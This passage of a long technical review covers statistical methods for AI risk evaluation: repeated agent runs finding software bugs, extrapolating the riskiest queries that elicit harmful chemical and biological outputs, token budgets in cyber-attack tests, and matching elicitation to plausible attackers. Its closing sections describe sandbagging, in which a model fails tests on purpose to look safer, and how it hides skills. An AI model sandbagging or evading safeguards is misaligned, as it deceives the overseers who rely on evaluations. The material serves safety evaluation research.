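All three curves predicted the number of fixes in the second half to within 12%. Their five-year forecasts are fairly close, but their eventual totals differ by a factor of 57. The lognormal curve did best in the test, but that is weak evidence for its eventual total of three-quarters of a million bugs in these repositories. Paina and colleagues conclude that the data give no finite upper bound.

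### Ten runs that kept finding more

PROBE mainly tests how well AI agents find bugs. When Paina and colleagues asked an agent to audit a whole repository in one session, it reported very little and found under 1% of the reference bugs. They therefore divided the 4,468 source files into 740 small groups and gave each group its own session. In each session, the agent received the full text of the group's files, a description of the project and excerpts from related code, but had no internet access or record of later changes. This raised the share of reference bugs found roughly tenfold.

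The best of ten models, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 20.8% of the reference bugs. At most 8.1% of any model's findings matched a reference bug, but most of the others seem to have been real bugs. A panel of AI judges, which had to demonstrate each bug by running code, confirmed 84% of a sample of the unmatched findings. The share confirmed ranged from 64% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 95% for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.4. One of the researchers graded 180 findings without seeing the panel's verdicts, was unsure about 43, and agreed with the panel on 93% of the findings where both reached a verdict.

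To study repetition, Paina and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna ten times and Muse Spark 1.3 five times. The first five Luna runs produced 5,689 distinct findings, and the next five raised the total to 7,472. They tried to explain how many findings appeared in exactly one run, exactly two, and so on up to ten.

The simplest model, the binomial, gives every finding the same chance p of appearing in a run. It estimated a total of 7,577, only 105 more than the runs had already found, although the last five runs had added 1,783. The beta-binomial model lets p vary between findings but still assumes a finite total. It fitted much better, but the remaining mismatch was far too large to be due to chance. The fit also kept improving as one parameter shrank towards zero, down to the smallest value the researchers allowed. Any estimate of the total would have depended on that arbitrary limit, so they did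 not report an estimate from this model.

The model that fitted was the stable-beta process. It has an infinite pool of findings, and the number with a chance near p is proportional to

p^(−1−σ) × (1 − p)^(c+σ−1).

The exponent σ, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly findings become more numerous as p approaches zero. The pool is infinite, but the chances of the rare findings shrink fast enough that each run makes a finite number of findings. The constant c affects how much the runs overlap. On average, two runs share (1 − σ)/(1 + c) of their findings. For Luna, σ is 0.29 and c is 0.25, which gives the observed overlap of 57%. For Muse Spark, σ is 0.26.

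After many runs, the expected number of distinct findings grows in proportion to the number of runs raised to the power σ. With Luna's fitted values, the model predicts about 16,700 distinct findings after 100 runs and 35,000 after 1,000, so ten times as many runs would give about twice as many findings. If σ were 0, the growth would be logarithmic, as in the Musa-Okumoto model, but the data favoured a positive σ.

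This is good evidence that Luna would report many more findings in further runs, but much weaker evidence that the growth would never stop. Paina and colleagues rejected two particular models with a finite total, and other finite models could fit. For example, removing from the fitted process every finding with a chance below one in a million per run would leave a finite pool of about 207,000 findings. The expected total after ten runs would fall by less than one finding, so no test on ten runs could tell the two versions apart.

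### Unlimited findings in a program with limited bugs

If a repository has U real bugs and the runs have made K distinct findings, at least K − U of the findings must be false. The false share is therefore at least

1 − U/K,

which approaches 100% if K grows without limit. For example, if the 20 repositories together contained 10,000 real bugs, at least 71% of the 35,000 findings forecast for 1,000 Luna runs would be false.

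This can happen even if individual runs don't get worse. Each run may report mostly real bugs, but the same real bugs recur across runs, while new false alarms keep adding to the total. Duplicates that the merging step misses would also add to it.

The judges' results do not rule out such a build-up. They confirmed 89% of the Luna findings on which they reached a verdict, but all of those findings came from a single run. According to the fitted model, findings that appear in only one of the ten runs (singletons) make up about 11% of an average run but 40% of the combined list. A sample from one run therefore provides little evidence about the findings that make the combined list grow. To check them, an evaluator would have to sample singletons from the combined list.

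Paina and colleagues suggest keeping only findings that recur. The findings that appeared in all ten Luna runs matched the maintainers' fixes 10.5% of the time, compared with 7.0% for an average run. But this filter leaves fewer bugs. Pooling everything from the five Muse Spark runs raised the share of reference bugs found from 15.9% to 26.7%. Verifying the rare findings instead of discarding them takes more work but keeps the real ones.

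### Which curves flattened on the Windows kernel

False alarms are less of a problem in the Windows study by Kim and colleagues because every report had to include a program that crashes the kernel. An automated judge ran each program on four fresh pairs of virtual machines and merged duplicates. The agents had a debugger and a disassembler, which turns machine code into a form people can read, but no internet access. The table shows how many distinct bugs each model found in the 12 components.

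| Model | First 2 million tokens per component | Third million | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 73 | 43 | 116 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42 | 14 | 56 |
| Grok 4.7 | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 | 2 | 19 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| GLM 5.3 | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 0 | 4 |

DeepSeek's curve flattened, as Grok's did. GPT-6 Luna also found nothing in the third million tokens, but this means little because it found only four bugs in total. Grok kept submitting reports, with 18 in the first million tokens and 12 in each of the next two million, but the share that were new bugs fell from 100% to 50% and then 8%.

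A growth model fitted after 2 million tokens would have worked for Grok and failed for GPT-6 Sol. When two periods of equal effort produce n₁ and n₂ bugs, the Goel-Okumoto ceiling is n₁²/(n₁ − n₂), the same formula as for removal-capture. Grok found 18 bugs in the first million tokens and 6 in the second, which gives a ceiling of 27 and a forecast of 2 for the third million. It found 1. Sol found 51 and then 22, which gives a ceiling of 90, but it had found 116 by the end of the third million. It found 43 of those in the third million, where Goel-Okumoto forecast 9, the logarithmic curve 14 and the power law 17.

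In all of Miller's models, the expected discovery rate can only fall, so none of them could have forecast a rise from 22 to 43. Chance may account for some of the rise, since each AI model had only one campaign per component and 99 of Sol's 116 bugs were in three components that read disk images. But each campaign was one long run in which the agent could build on its earlier work, and growth models are better suited to repeated independent runs.

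Even the flat curves ended well below the number of bugs in the software. Kim and colleagues identified 228 vulnerabilities in the Windows version they tested that were fixed by updates from January to September 2026. The fixes for only 58 of these blocked any of the seven models' crash programs. They also ran GPT-6 Sol ten more times across the 12 components, with various disassemblers and a smaller budget. These runs found 76 previously unknown bugs that no model had found in the main comparison and that still crashed a Windows version nine months newer. Of these 76 bugs, 58 appeared in only one run.

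WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* suggests that AI may eventually find all the bugs it can in existing software, after which only better models would find more. It also reports that researchers at Arizona State University found about 300 flaws with older GPT models, about 600 after improving the workflow, and about 1,000 after training the models on the properties of known vulnerabilities. Their benchmark was Claude Mythos's results on the Linux kernel.

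## Forecasting the most dangerous query at deployment scale

A search for bugs runs a model on the same program many times, but a public chatbot receives billions of different queries. Most of the danger may come from the few queries most likely to elicit harmful behaviour, and an evaluation of a thousand queries will probably include none of them. Repeating those thousand queries would give a more precise estimate of each one's risk, but would not show how much riskier the worst of a million others might be.

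*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from the riskiest queries in a small sample to the riskiest in a much larger one. Hughes and colleagues (2024) had already found that as the number of attempts grows, the share of a benchmark's harmful requests that get past a model's safeguards rises predictably.

### From refusals to a straight line

The method starts from each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that one response to the query shows the behaviour in question. Even for a query that the model nearly always refuses, p shows how close the query comes to working. The evaluator converts p into a score,

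ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. The score is about −3.1 when p is one in 10 billion, −1.9 when it is one in 1,000 and 0.4 when it is one half. Every score, however high, corresponds to a p below 1, so extending a line of scores can't produce an impossible probability.

The evaluator then ranks the queries. In a sample of m queries, the i-th highest score is one that about i/(m + 1) of all queries should exceed. If S(ψ) is the share of all queries that score above ψ, the method assumes that for high scores

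ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. Jones and colleagues find a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores. The score that one query in n exceeds is the one at which S(ψ) = 1/n:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

Converting this score back into a probability, p = exp(−e^(−ψ)), gives the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

The case for a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many observations. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, exceeds x with probability

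1 − exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/β)),

where μ and β set its position and width. For large x this is nearly e^(−(x−μ)/β), and the logarithm of that is a straight line. The other two types apply to values with a heavier tail or with a fixed maximum.

Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel type because of an analogy with training, where the logarithm of a language model's prediction error falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of computing power grows. Picking the riskiest query from a growing number of queries is also a kind of optimisation, so the highest score might follow a similar rule. The analogy is a reason to try a straight-line fit, but the fit still has to be tested.

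### A worked forecast and three kinds of risk

Suppose that an evaluator measures p for 1,000 queries, and that the ten highest scores are −1.90, −2.12, −2.15, −2.26, −2.30, −2.31, −2.37, −2.38, −2.43 and −2.45. The riskiest query has a p of 0.12% and the tenth about 0.001%. The fitted line is

ln S(ψ) = −4.31ψ − 15.17.

For 100,000 queries, ln n is 11.51, so the forecast score is (11.51 − 15.17)/4.31 = −0.85, which corresponds to a p of about 10%.

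| Queries | Forecast p of the riskiest query | Chance of at least one harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.11% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1.9% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 9.7% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 25% | nearly 100% |

The middle column forecasts the worst-query risk, which is the highest p among the n queries. The last column is the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one query produces the behaviour when the model answers each query once:

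1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

At 100,000 queries, even the riskiest query would probably fail to elicit a harmful response, but the model would more likely than not produce at least one across all of them. An evaluator can also forecast the behaviour frequency, which is the share of queries with p above a chosen threshold. For a threshold of 50%, the line gives about one query in 19 million.

These forecasts are sensitive to individual queries. If the riskiest of the 1,000 had scored −2.00 instead of −1.90, the forecast p for 100,000 queries would be 5.8% instead of 9.7%.

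### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main tests, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. For most of these tests, p was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the tested model's word probabilities without sampling responses. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

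They compared the straight line with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so extrapolates from typical queries. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of 10.

| Quantity forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

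An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, and an error of 2.4 is a factor of about 250. Even so, 72% of the straight-line forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of 10 of the truth. If the 72% and the average error of 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Larger samples helped. The share within a factor of 10 was 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, but with only 100 queries and a deployment of 10,000, the straight line was no better than the baseline.

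The straight-line forecasts underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimating this risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. An evaluator who knew the exact risk level that one query in n exceeds would still underestimate the riskiest of n queries 63% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of them exceeds that level. The straight-line forecasts were underestimates less often than this, so they tended to be too high.

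The method also worked on less adversarial queries. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different sets of instructions for ordinary jobs, then asked multiple-choice questions in which one answer was a misaligned action, such as seeking power. Forecasts of the model's highest probability of choosing that answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. All of these Claude models are from 2024 and are several generations old.

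### Whether the sample reaches the tail

Extrapolating from the ten highest scores works only if the line stays straight beyond them. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested this on eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They used prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real chats, and defined p as the chance that the response begins with an offensive word. When they extrapolated from 44 prompts, the forecast was too low for every model. At each model's worst deployment size, the highest p was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend by model size. But 44 prompts is less than half the smallest sample that Jones and colleagues used, and choosing the worst deployment size for each model exaggerates the usual error.

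Some of the error is noise from the small sample, which tends to make forecasts too high when the line is fitted to ten points. If the tail curves, the forecast can be too high or too low. If the sample lacks a rare kind of query that users will send, the forecast will tend to be too low. For example, a kind that makes up one query in 10,000 will be missing from a sample of 1,000 about 90% of the time, but will appear about ten times in 100,000 queries.

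When Schwarzer and Niekum used 5,000 prompts to forecast a deployment of 50,000, their forecasts were too high on average for four of the five scores they tried, which included the length and toxicity of responses. They think some of these scores flatten out near a maximum. An evaluator therefore can't correct the forecasts by adding a standard safety margin.

Checking the shape of a tail takes far more than ten points. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) studied the tail index, which is zero for a Gumbel-type tail, positive for a heavier tail and negative for a tail with a maximum. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, where the 100 highest scores formed the tail, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the index from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the two values were 0.91 and 0.92. The pilot data had passed a standard test of fit, so the test evidently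 could not reveal that the difference was sampling noise. Zhou calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 takes at least 1,570 tail points in each group.

One of Zhou's results better supports the straight line. Toxicity scores from four models, rescaled with a different formula from the one Jones and colleagues used, had tail indices between −0.18 and 0, close to the Gumbel type.

An evaluator can also avoid extrapolation by working towards rare behaviour in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start with random prompts, keep those with the most severe results, generate variations on them and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, the prompts left after three rounds represent about one in 1,000 of the original distribution. The tests included two newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few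 as 200 evaluations. However, these two models were tested for overlong responses, and the prompts came from a mathematical procedure, not from users. Changing that procedure changed the estimates substantially, and the researchers do not present them as rates for real use.

Schwarzer and Niekum suggest instead fine-tuning the model until forecasts from small samples match results on larger ones. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. They warn that such training can make the risk score a worse measure of real risk, because the score may fall without the model becoming safer.

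### Whether users will send similar queries

Jones and colleagues drew their evaluation and deployment queries from the same source, so their tests measured only the effect of sending more queries. Real users may send queries that differ from those in the evaluation set. The researchers reply that past queries will often be representative of future ones, and that developers can sample from earlier usage or run a small beta test.

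Evidence from OpenAI gives this reply some support. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took users' conversations with earlier GPT-5 models and generated the next response with a newer model. For GPT-5.4, using conversations from the previous model's users instead of its own users changed estimated misbehaviour rates by at most a factor of about 2.5. Differences between the test environment and the real product caused larger errors. Forecasts from recent conversations were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, compared with 2.44 for forecasts from WildChat, which dates from 2023 and 2024.

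Those results concern behaviour common enough to be counted, and don't cover much rarer failures. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that, in a large enough deployment, two sets of queries can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ enormously in their riskiest queries. When they sampled only the mildest kind of prompt in the password game, the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases.

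Like pass@k, the method does not cover attackers who learn from earlier refusals. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to later research.

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* tests its forecasts only for deployments up to about a thousand times as large as the evaluation, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would mean running billions of queries. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is six orders of magnitude, twice as far as the longest tests, and a larger deployment is more likely to include kinds of query that the sample lacked. The paper argues that reaching that scale takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. Anthropic compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. Many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops abruptly, and shallow measurements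 would not reveal it.

Jones and colleagues also suggest that developers keep forecasting after release. Refitting the line as real queries arrive shortens the extrapolation and lets developers track changes in what users send.

### Measuring the chance of a harmful response

The probability of one specific sentence is a crude measure of harm, because a model can give the same information in many other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test, sampling 100 or 500 responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counting those that contained a key term. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries had an average error of 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 when assuming that the riskiest query in deployment would be no worse than the riskiest in the sample. The errors were much smaller than in the main tests, but the probabilities were also much larger, which left less room for error.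 A response can also contain the key term and still be useless to an attacker.

Sampling also takes a lot of compute. A hundred responses usually aren't enough to distinguish a p of 0.1% from zero, and the method needs ten good measurements from the riskiest queries. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to reduce the number of responses needed. They alter a model so that it gives harmful responses more often, and have another model judge which responses are harmful. They then weight each harmful response by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the altered one. If half of the altered model's responses are harmful, and the original was 5,000 times less likely to write each of those, then p is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000.

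This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri) reports a thirtyfold reduction in samples on Qwen 3 4B, achieved by sampling from a blend of the model and a less safe variant. Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on a model they reach only through a company's website or API.

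Angell and colleagues also show that testing only one response per query can miss many requests that can draw harmful responses. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each of 313 harmful requests once, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful response. With 10,000 random samples per request, 74% drew at least one. Small changes in wording also mattered. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the riskiest of 25 rewordings raised the estimated p from about one in a million to 19%.

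They then estimated p for 7,725 reworded requests and used a random 30% of them to predict how risky the worst request in the other 70% would be. The predictions were close to the actual results. However, the larger group had only about 2.3 times as many requests as the sample, and rewordings of the same request could appear in both groups, so this test was much easier than forecasting from 1,000 queries to 90,000.

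## When longer runs or better tools change the curve

Every estimator described so far forecasts the results of drawing more samples from the same process. A pass@k model fitted to runs of 5 million tokens predicts the results of more runs of that length, and an unseen-species estimate from one scaffold predicts what more runs with that scaffold would produce. Using a longer run, a new scaffold, fine-tuning or a later version of the model creates a different process, with its own p for each task.

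Suppose a task takes at least 6 million tokens of work, so a run that stops at 5 million has p = 0, and suppose a run of 50 million has p = 0.3. A thousand short runs would use 5 billion tokens and all fail, and the rule of three would correctly give an upper bound of about 0.3% on p for a short run. Ten long runs would use a tenth as many tokens and have a 97% chance of at least one success, but we could not learn this from any number of short runs. A beta-binomial model fitted to the short runs would wrongly forecast that enough of them would solve the task, and its forecast would not account for how easily a longer run could.

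### Tasks that models solve only in long runs

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes tests that the institute ran alongside Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks. Both used much larger budgets than usual, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and up to 1,000 turns at Irregular. The scaffold condensed the earlier part of each run as the run continued, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

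The average success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. This pattern can't continue indefinitely, because the rate can't exceed 100%. AISI reports it for narrow, self-contained tasks, not for its simulated networks, and says it made enough runs to show the effect but too few to measure success rates precisely. The average run at the 50-million limit cost about $10 and the most expensive under $60, so even an attacker with little money could afford several.

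The Last Ones is AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator with a limit of 10 million would have recorded no completions, however many runs they made. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports tests on AISI's simulated networks with up to 100 million tokens, and AISI expects that performance would still improve beyond that.

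A larger token budget also changes estimates of how long a task a model can complete. AISI's 80% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. Increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate for the most capable models from about 2 hours to about 14. Progress also looked faster at the larger budget, where the trend in time horizons among models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper.

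The 14-hour figure is itself an extrapolation. In its earlier post, AISI said that the longest task in the suite was 12 hours, that only six tasks were 8 hours or longer, and that success rates without the 2.5-million-token limit were too high to calculate a horizon. The direction of the change is much better supported than its size. For example, GPT-5.5 did not reliably solve one of those six long tasks within 2.5 million tokens, but solved it on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

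When the token budget is fixed, the longest tasks are the first to exceed it, so a model may fail tasks it could solve with more tokens. For each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any model had needed with the time a skilled person would take. The tokens needed rose roughly in proportion to human time, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work. Individual tasks vary widely around this trend, but an evaluator can use it to check whether a budget is plausible for a task before interpreting repeated failures.

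### Where longer runs stopped helping

The benefit of longer runs differs greatly between subjects. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) describe the methods behind AISI's wider comparison in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. Each model had ten runs at each task. In five runs, the model was told after each answer whether the answer was correct, and in the other five it was told only that the answer had been saved. It could submit up to 999 answers per run, and on the pass-or-fail benchmarks a run succeeded if any answer was correct.

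| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
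| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The small gain on TerminalBench partly reflects a small increase in the budget, and all six models were still improving at the limit. HealthBench is the clearest plateau, since a budget 600 times as large made almost no difference. (The FrontierMath result is less certain than it looks, because it comes from only twelve problems.)

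Even the HealthBench plateau depends on the set-up. To avoid waste, McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. At least 99.5% of the HealthBench runs ended this way, so hardly any used the 10 million tokens available. The models had run out of new answers within a run, which is weak evidence about what they could do with 10 million tokens of productive work. Separate runs of the same model on the same questions did produce new answers, and the success rate rose with the number of attempts. Counting scores above the median as successes, one run with the full budget succeeded on 50% of the tasks, while ten runs, each with a tenth of the budget, produced at least one success on 78%.

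Other studies also found limits. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models and found that performance plateaued as runs got longer. Parallel runs helped less than they might have because the agents often failed to pick out their own correct attempts. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) asked models to investigate a recorded cyberattack from system logs, as a company's defenders would. Doubling the spending limit for DeepSeek V4 Flash raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

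A run that hits its limit did not necessarily need a higher one. In an exercise described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model typically used up its whole token budget on failed attempts, which suggested that it needed more. But when the researchers calculated success rates for a range of smaller limits, they found signs that the model was spending many of its tokens unproductively.

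### Many short runs or a few long ones

With a fixed budget, an evaluator or attacker can make one long run or several short ones. Suppose a long run costs as much as m short runs. If the runs are independent, the long run is more likely to solve the task when

p(long) > 1 − (1 − p(short))^m.

The task in the opening example has p = 0 for a short run and 0.3 for a run ten times as long, so only long runs can solve it. Another task might have p = 0.05 for a short run and 0.3 for a long one, perhaps because success depends on choosing the right approach at the start. Ten short runs would then solve it 40% of the time, compared with 30% for one long run. A list of tasks may contain both kinds, in which case neither way of using the budget is best for every task.

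McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short runs on all five benchmarks. At the largest budgets, splitting one run into ten raised the average success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, from 66% to 72% on TerminalBench, and by about 3 percentage points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. On the last three benchmarks, ten short runs overtook one long run only near the top of the budget range, because at smaller budgets each short run ended before it could make much progress. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run.

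These comparisons hold the token limit equal, but not the number of tokens used. Most failed runs on Humanity's Last Exam ended early because the model repeated itself, so much of the single run's token limit went unused. Ten runs may therefore do better partly because they use more of the available tokens.

Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, studied when an agent should stop and start over. They used tasks with a graded score, such as packing shapes tightly or making code run faster, so they could follow an agent's progress within a run. They converted comparisons between results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

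Independent attempts provide an exact reference. Among n + m independent attempts, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best of n beats the best of the other m with probability n/(n + m). On the Elo scale this is a lead of

400 × log₁₀(n/m).

Using ten times as many tokens on fresh attempts therefore gains 400 points on any task. A long run is worth continuing while it gains more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens.

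Liu and colleagues ran four agents on 14 problems, with up to 100 million tokens per run. The agents often improved faster than the reference at first, and all fell below it by the largest budgets. On a packing puzzle, the model Kimi K2.7 reached the crossover at 38 million tokens. For a total of 100 million, they compared six ways of dividing the budget, and three runs did best. The ratings imply that the best result of three runs would beat a single long run about 82% of the time and the best of ten short runs about 89% of the time. (Their rule of dividing the total by the crossover point gives 2.6. The formula rounds down, which would mean two runs, but they give the answer as three.)

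The agents slowed down before they reached the limits of the tasks. Liu and colleagues compared progress over time in a programming contest and found that two agents levelled off during runs of several days, while the ten best human contestants kept improving and overtook both. One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that an agent commits early to an approach and refines it instead of reconsidering. If so, a fresh run helps because it may start with a better approach, and a scaffold that made the agent reconsider might help even more.

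### New scaffolds, refusals and checkpoints

A scaffold can change how attempts combine as well as how good each one is. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter model a budget of 100 agents on 12 long tasks, including writing exploits. The best result from independent agents soon stopped improving as they added more. When they divided the agents into ten teams of ten, whose members worked together, the best team beat the best independent agent on 10 of the 12 tasks. It also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where they tried one. An evaluator who had seen only the independent runs would have set the model's upper limit too low.

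Much simpler changes can matter as much. In PROBE, dividing repositories into small groups of files raised the share of bugs found roughly tenfold. Training can also change the curve, as it did when Arizona State University researchers trained their models on the properties of known vulnerabilities.

A model's refusals can hide its abilities completely. Kassianik and colleagues recorded a score of 0% for Claude Fable 5 on Cybench, a set of 39 hacking challenges, because it refused all 117 attempts before using any tool. If an evaluator treated these refusals as ordinary failures, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 2.6% on the average success rate. That bound would fairly describe the model with its safeguards working, but it would not apply once an attacker got around them.

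Even two versions of one model can have different curves. After its first report on Claude Mythos Preview, AISI tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the model. The newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier one. With ten attempts each, chance could easily account for that difference. But the newer version also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

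Progress between models can be more abrupt. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards disabled, both Astra models solved it in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. More runs of GPT-5.6 Sol would not have helped predict this jump.

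However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. An evaluator who wants to know what attackers can do with all the available models should keep the older results, especially since running a mix of models can find more than rerunning the best one.

### Matching the effort of plausible attackers

Barnett and Thiergart's doubts about upper bounds have less force if testers need only match the people who might misuse the model. Redwood Research calls this approach human-bounding elicitation. Testers stand in for the attackers, and the bound holds if the testers have more skill and labour than the attackers. A team of 100 full-time contractors, for example, would probably outdo any terrorist acting alone.

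The argument applies only to a deployment in which the model and its surroundings stay the same, so developers have to repeat the test as public methods improve. They also have to keep the model secure, or they cannot respond when a repeated test shows new danger. The comparison fails if the company releases the model's weights, since no team of contractors can match everyone who might then work on it for years.

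Testers have to match attackers in number of attempts as well as skill. At AISI's average of about $10 per run, an attacker with $10,000 could make a thousand attempts of up to 50 million tokens each. By the earlier calculation, an evaluator would need about 58,400 straight failures, costing about $584,000, to conclude that this attacker has at most a 5% chance of succeeding on one task. Because matching a patient attacker by repetition alone is expensive, testers may need to rely on better methods or milestones.

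AISI's elicitation protocol covers how attackers differ in their ability to build scaffolds, the subject knowledge needed to write good prompts and judge the answers, and the computing power they can afford. An evaluator could run separate tests for, say, a novice with a chatbot and a skilled group with its own scaffold. The protocol also cites research in which better elicitation improved results by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, so the choice of attacker can affect results as much as the choice of model.

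In 2024, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published example guidelines that tried to allow for improvements testers had not yet made. The guidelines sort failures by how easily someone could fix them. METR calls a failure spurious if it has a simple, general fix, such as when a model refuses on ethical grounds, software cuts off the instructions, or a wrongly set token limit ends the run too soon. It advises evaluators to fix these failures and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. If the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea, METR advises them to try to improve the model on practice tasks but accept any failures that remain in the final test.

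Counting spurious failures as successes moves a score closer to an upper bound, but the result depends on the evaluators' judgment of what is easy to fix. METR described its categories as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation this way. It suggested checking the result by asking another team to try to improve it substantially.

### Models that fail on purpose

A model might also underperform deliberately, for example to appear safer than it is, which is called sandbagging. If it always fails a task on purpose during testing, its p in the test is zero, whatever it could do otherwise. Ten thousand failures would then give a very low limit that badly misrepresents what the model can do. No sampling formula can correct for this, because deliberate failures look the same in the record as real ones.

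Even if testers match the attackers' skill, the model may behave differently after release. Redwood Research treats this as a separate problem and considers two remedies. One is to test a version of the model trained to comply with every request. This should remove ordinary refusals but might leave sandbagging that appears only on a few important tasks. The other is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous skill itself, which works only under certain conditions.

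Training can correct sandbagging only if the model also underperforms during the training. If developers train on five dangerous tasks and test on five others, a model that sandbags on only one of the test tasks would keep doing so. The training also has to reward good performance, which is difficult if the model can do things that human graders can't recognise or human experts can't demonstrate. Finally, the training has to change the behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model could avoid trying the strategies that work, so they would never earn a reward.

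Developers can test their elicitation methods on a model trained to hide a skill, such as one that performs well only when the prompt contains a password. If fine-tuning recovers the skill without the password, that is evidence that the method works. But a model that underperforms without having been trained to may do so through a different mechanism, and developers cannot check whether they have recovered a skill they have never seen.

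### Measuring attempts and run length together

An evaluator can measure how much the budget matters from long runs alone, because the record of each run shows when it succeeded and so whether a shorter run would have succeeded too. Kassianik and colleagues did this for DeepSeek V4 Flash on Cybench. The model succeeded in 86.4% of attempts with a limit of $2.10 per attempt, and based on the same runs, it would have succeeded in 76.1% with a limit of $0.80.

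Cutting long runs short to estimate results under a smaller limit works only if the agent would have behaved the same way under that limit. METR (2026) points out that a person who expects to work for a day plans differently from one who expects to work for a week. The agents in the Cybench test did not know their budgets, so cutting their runs short was reasonable. If attackers would tell the agent its budget, the evaluator should too, and then needs separate runs at each length.

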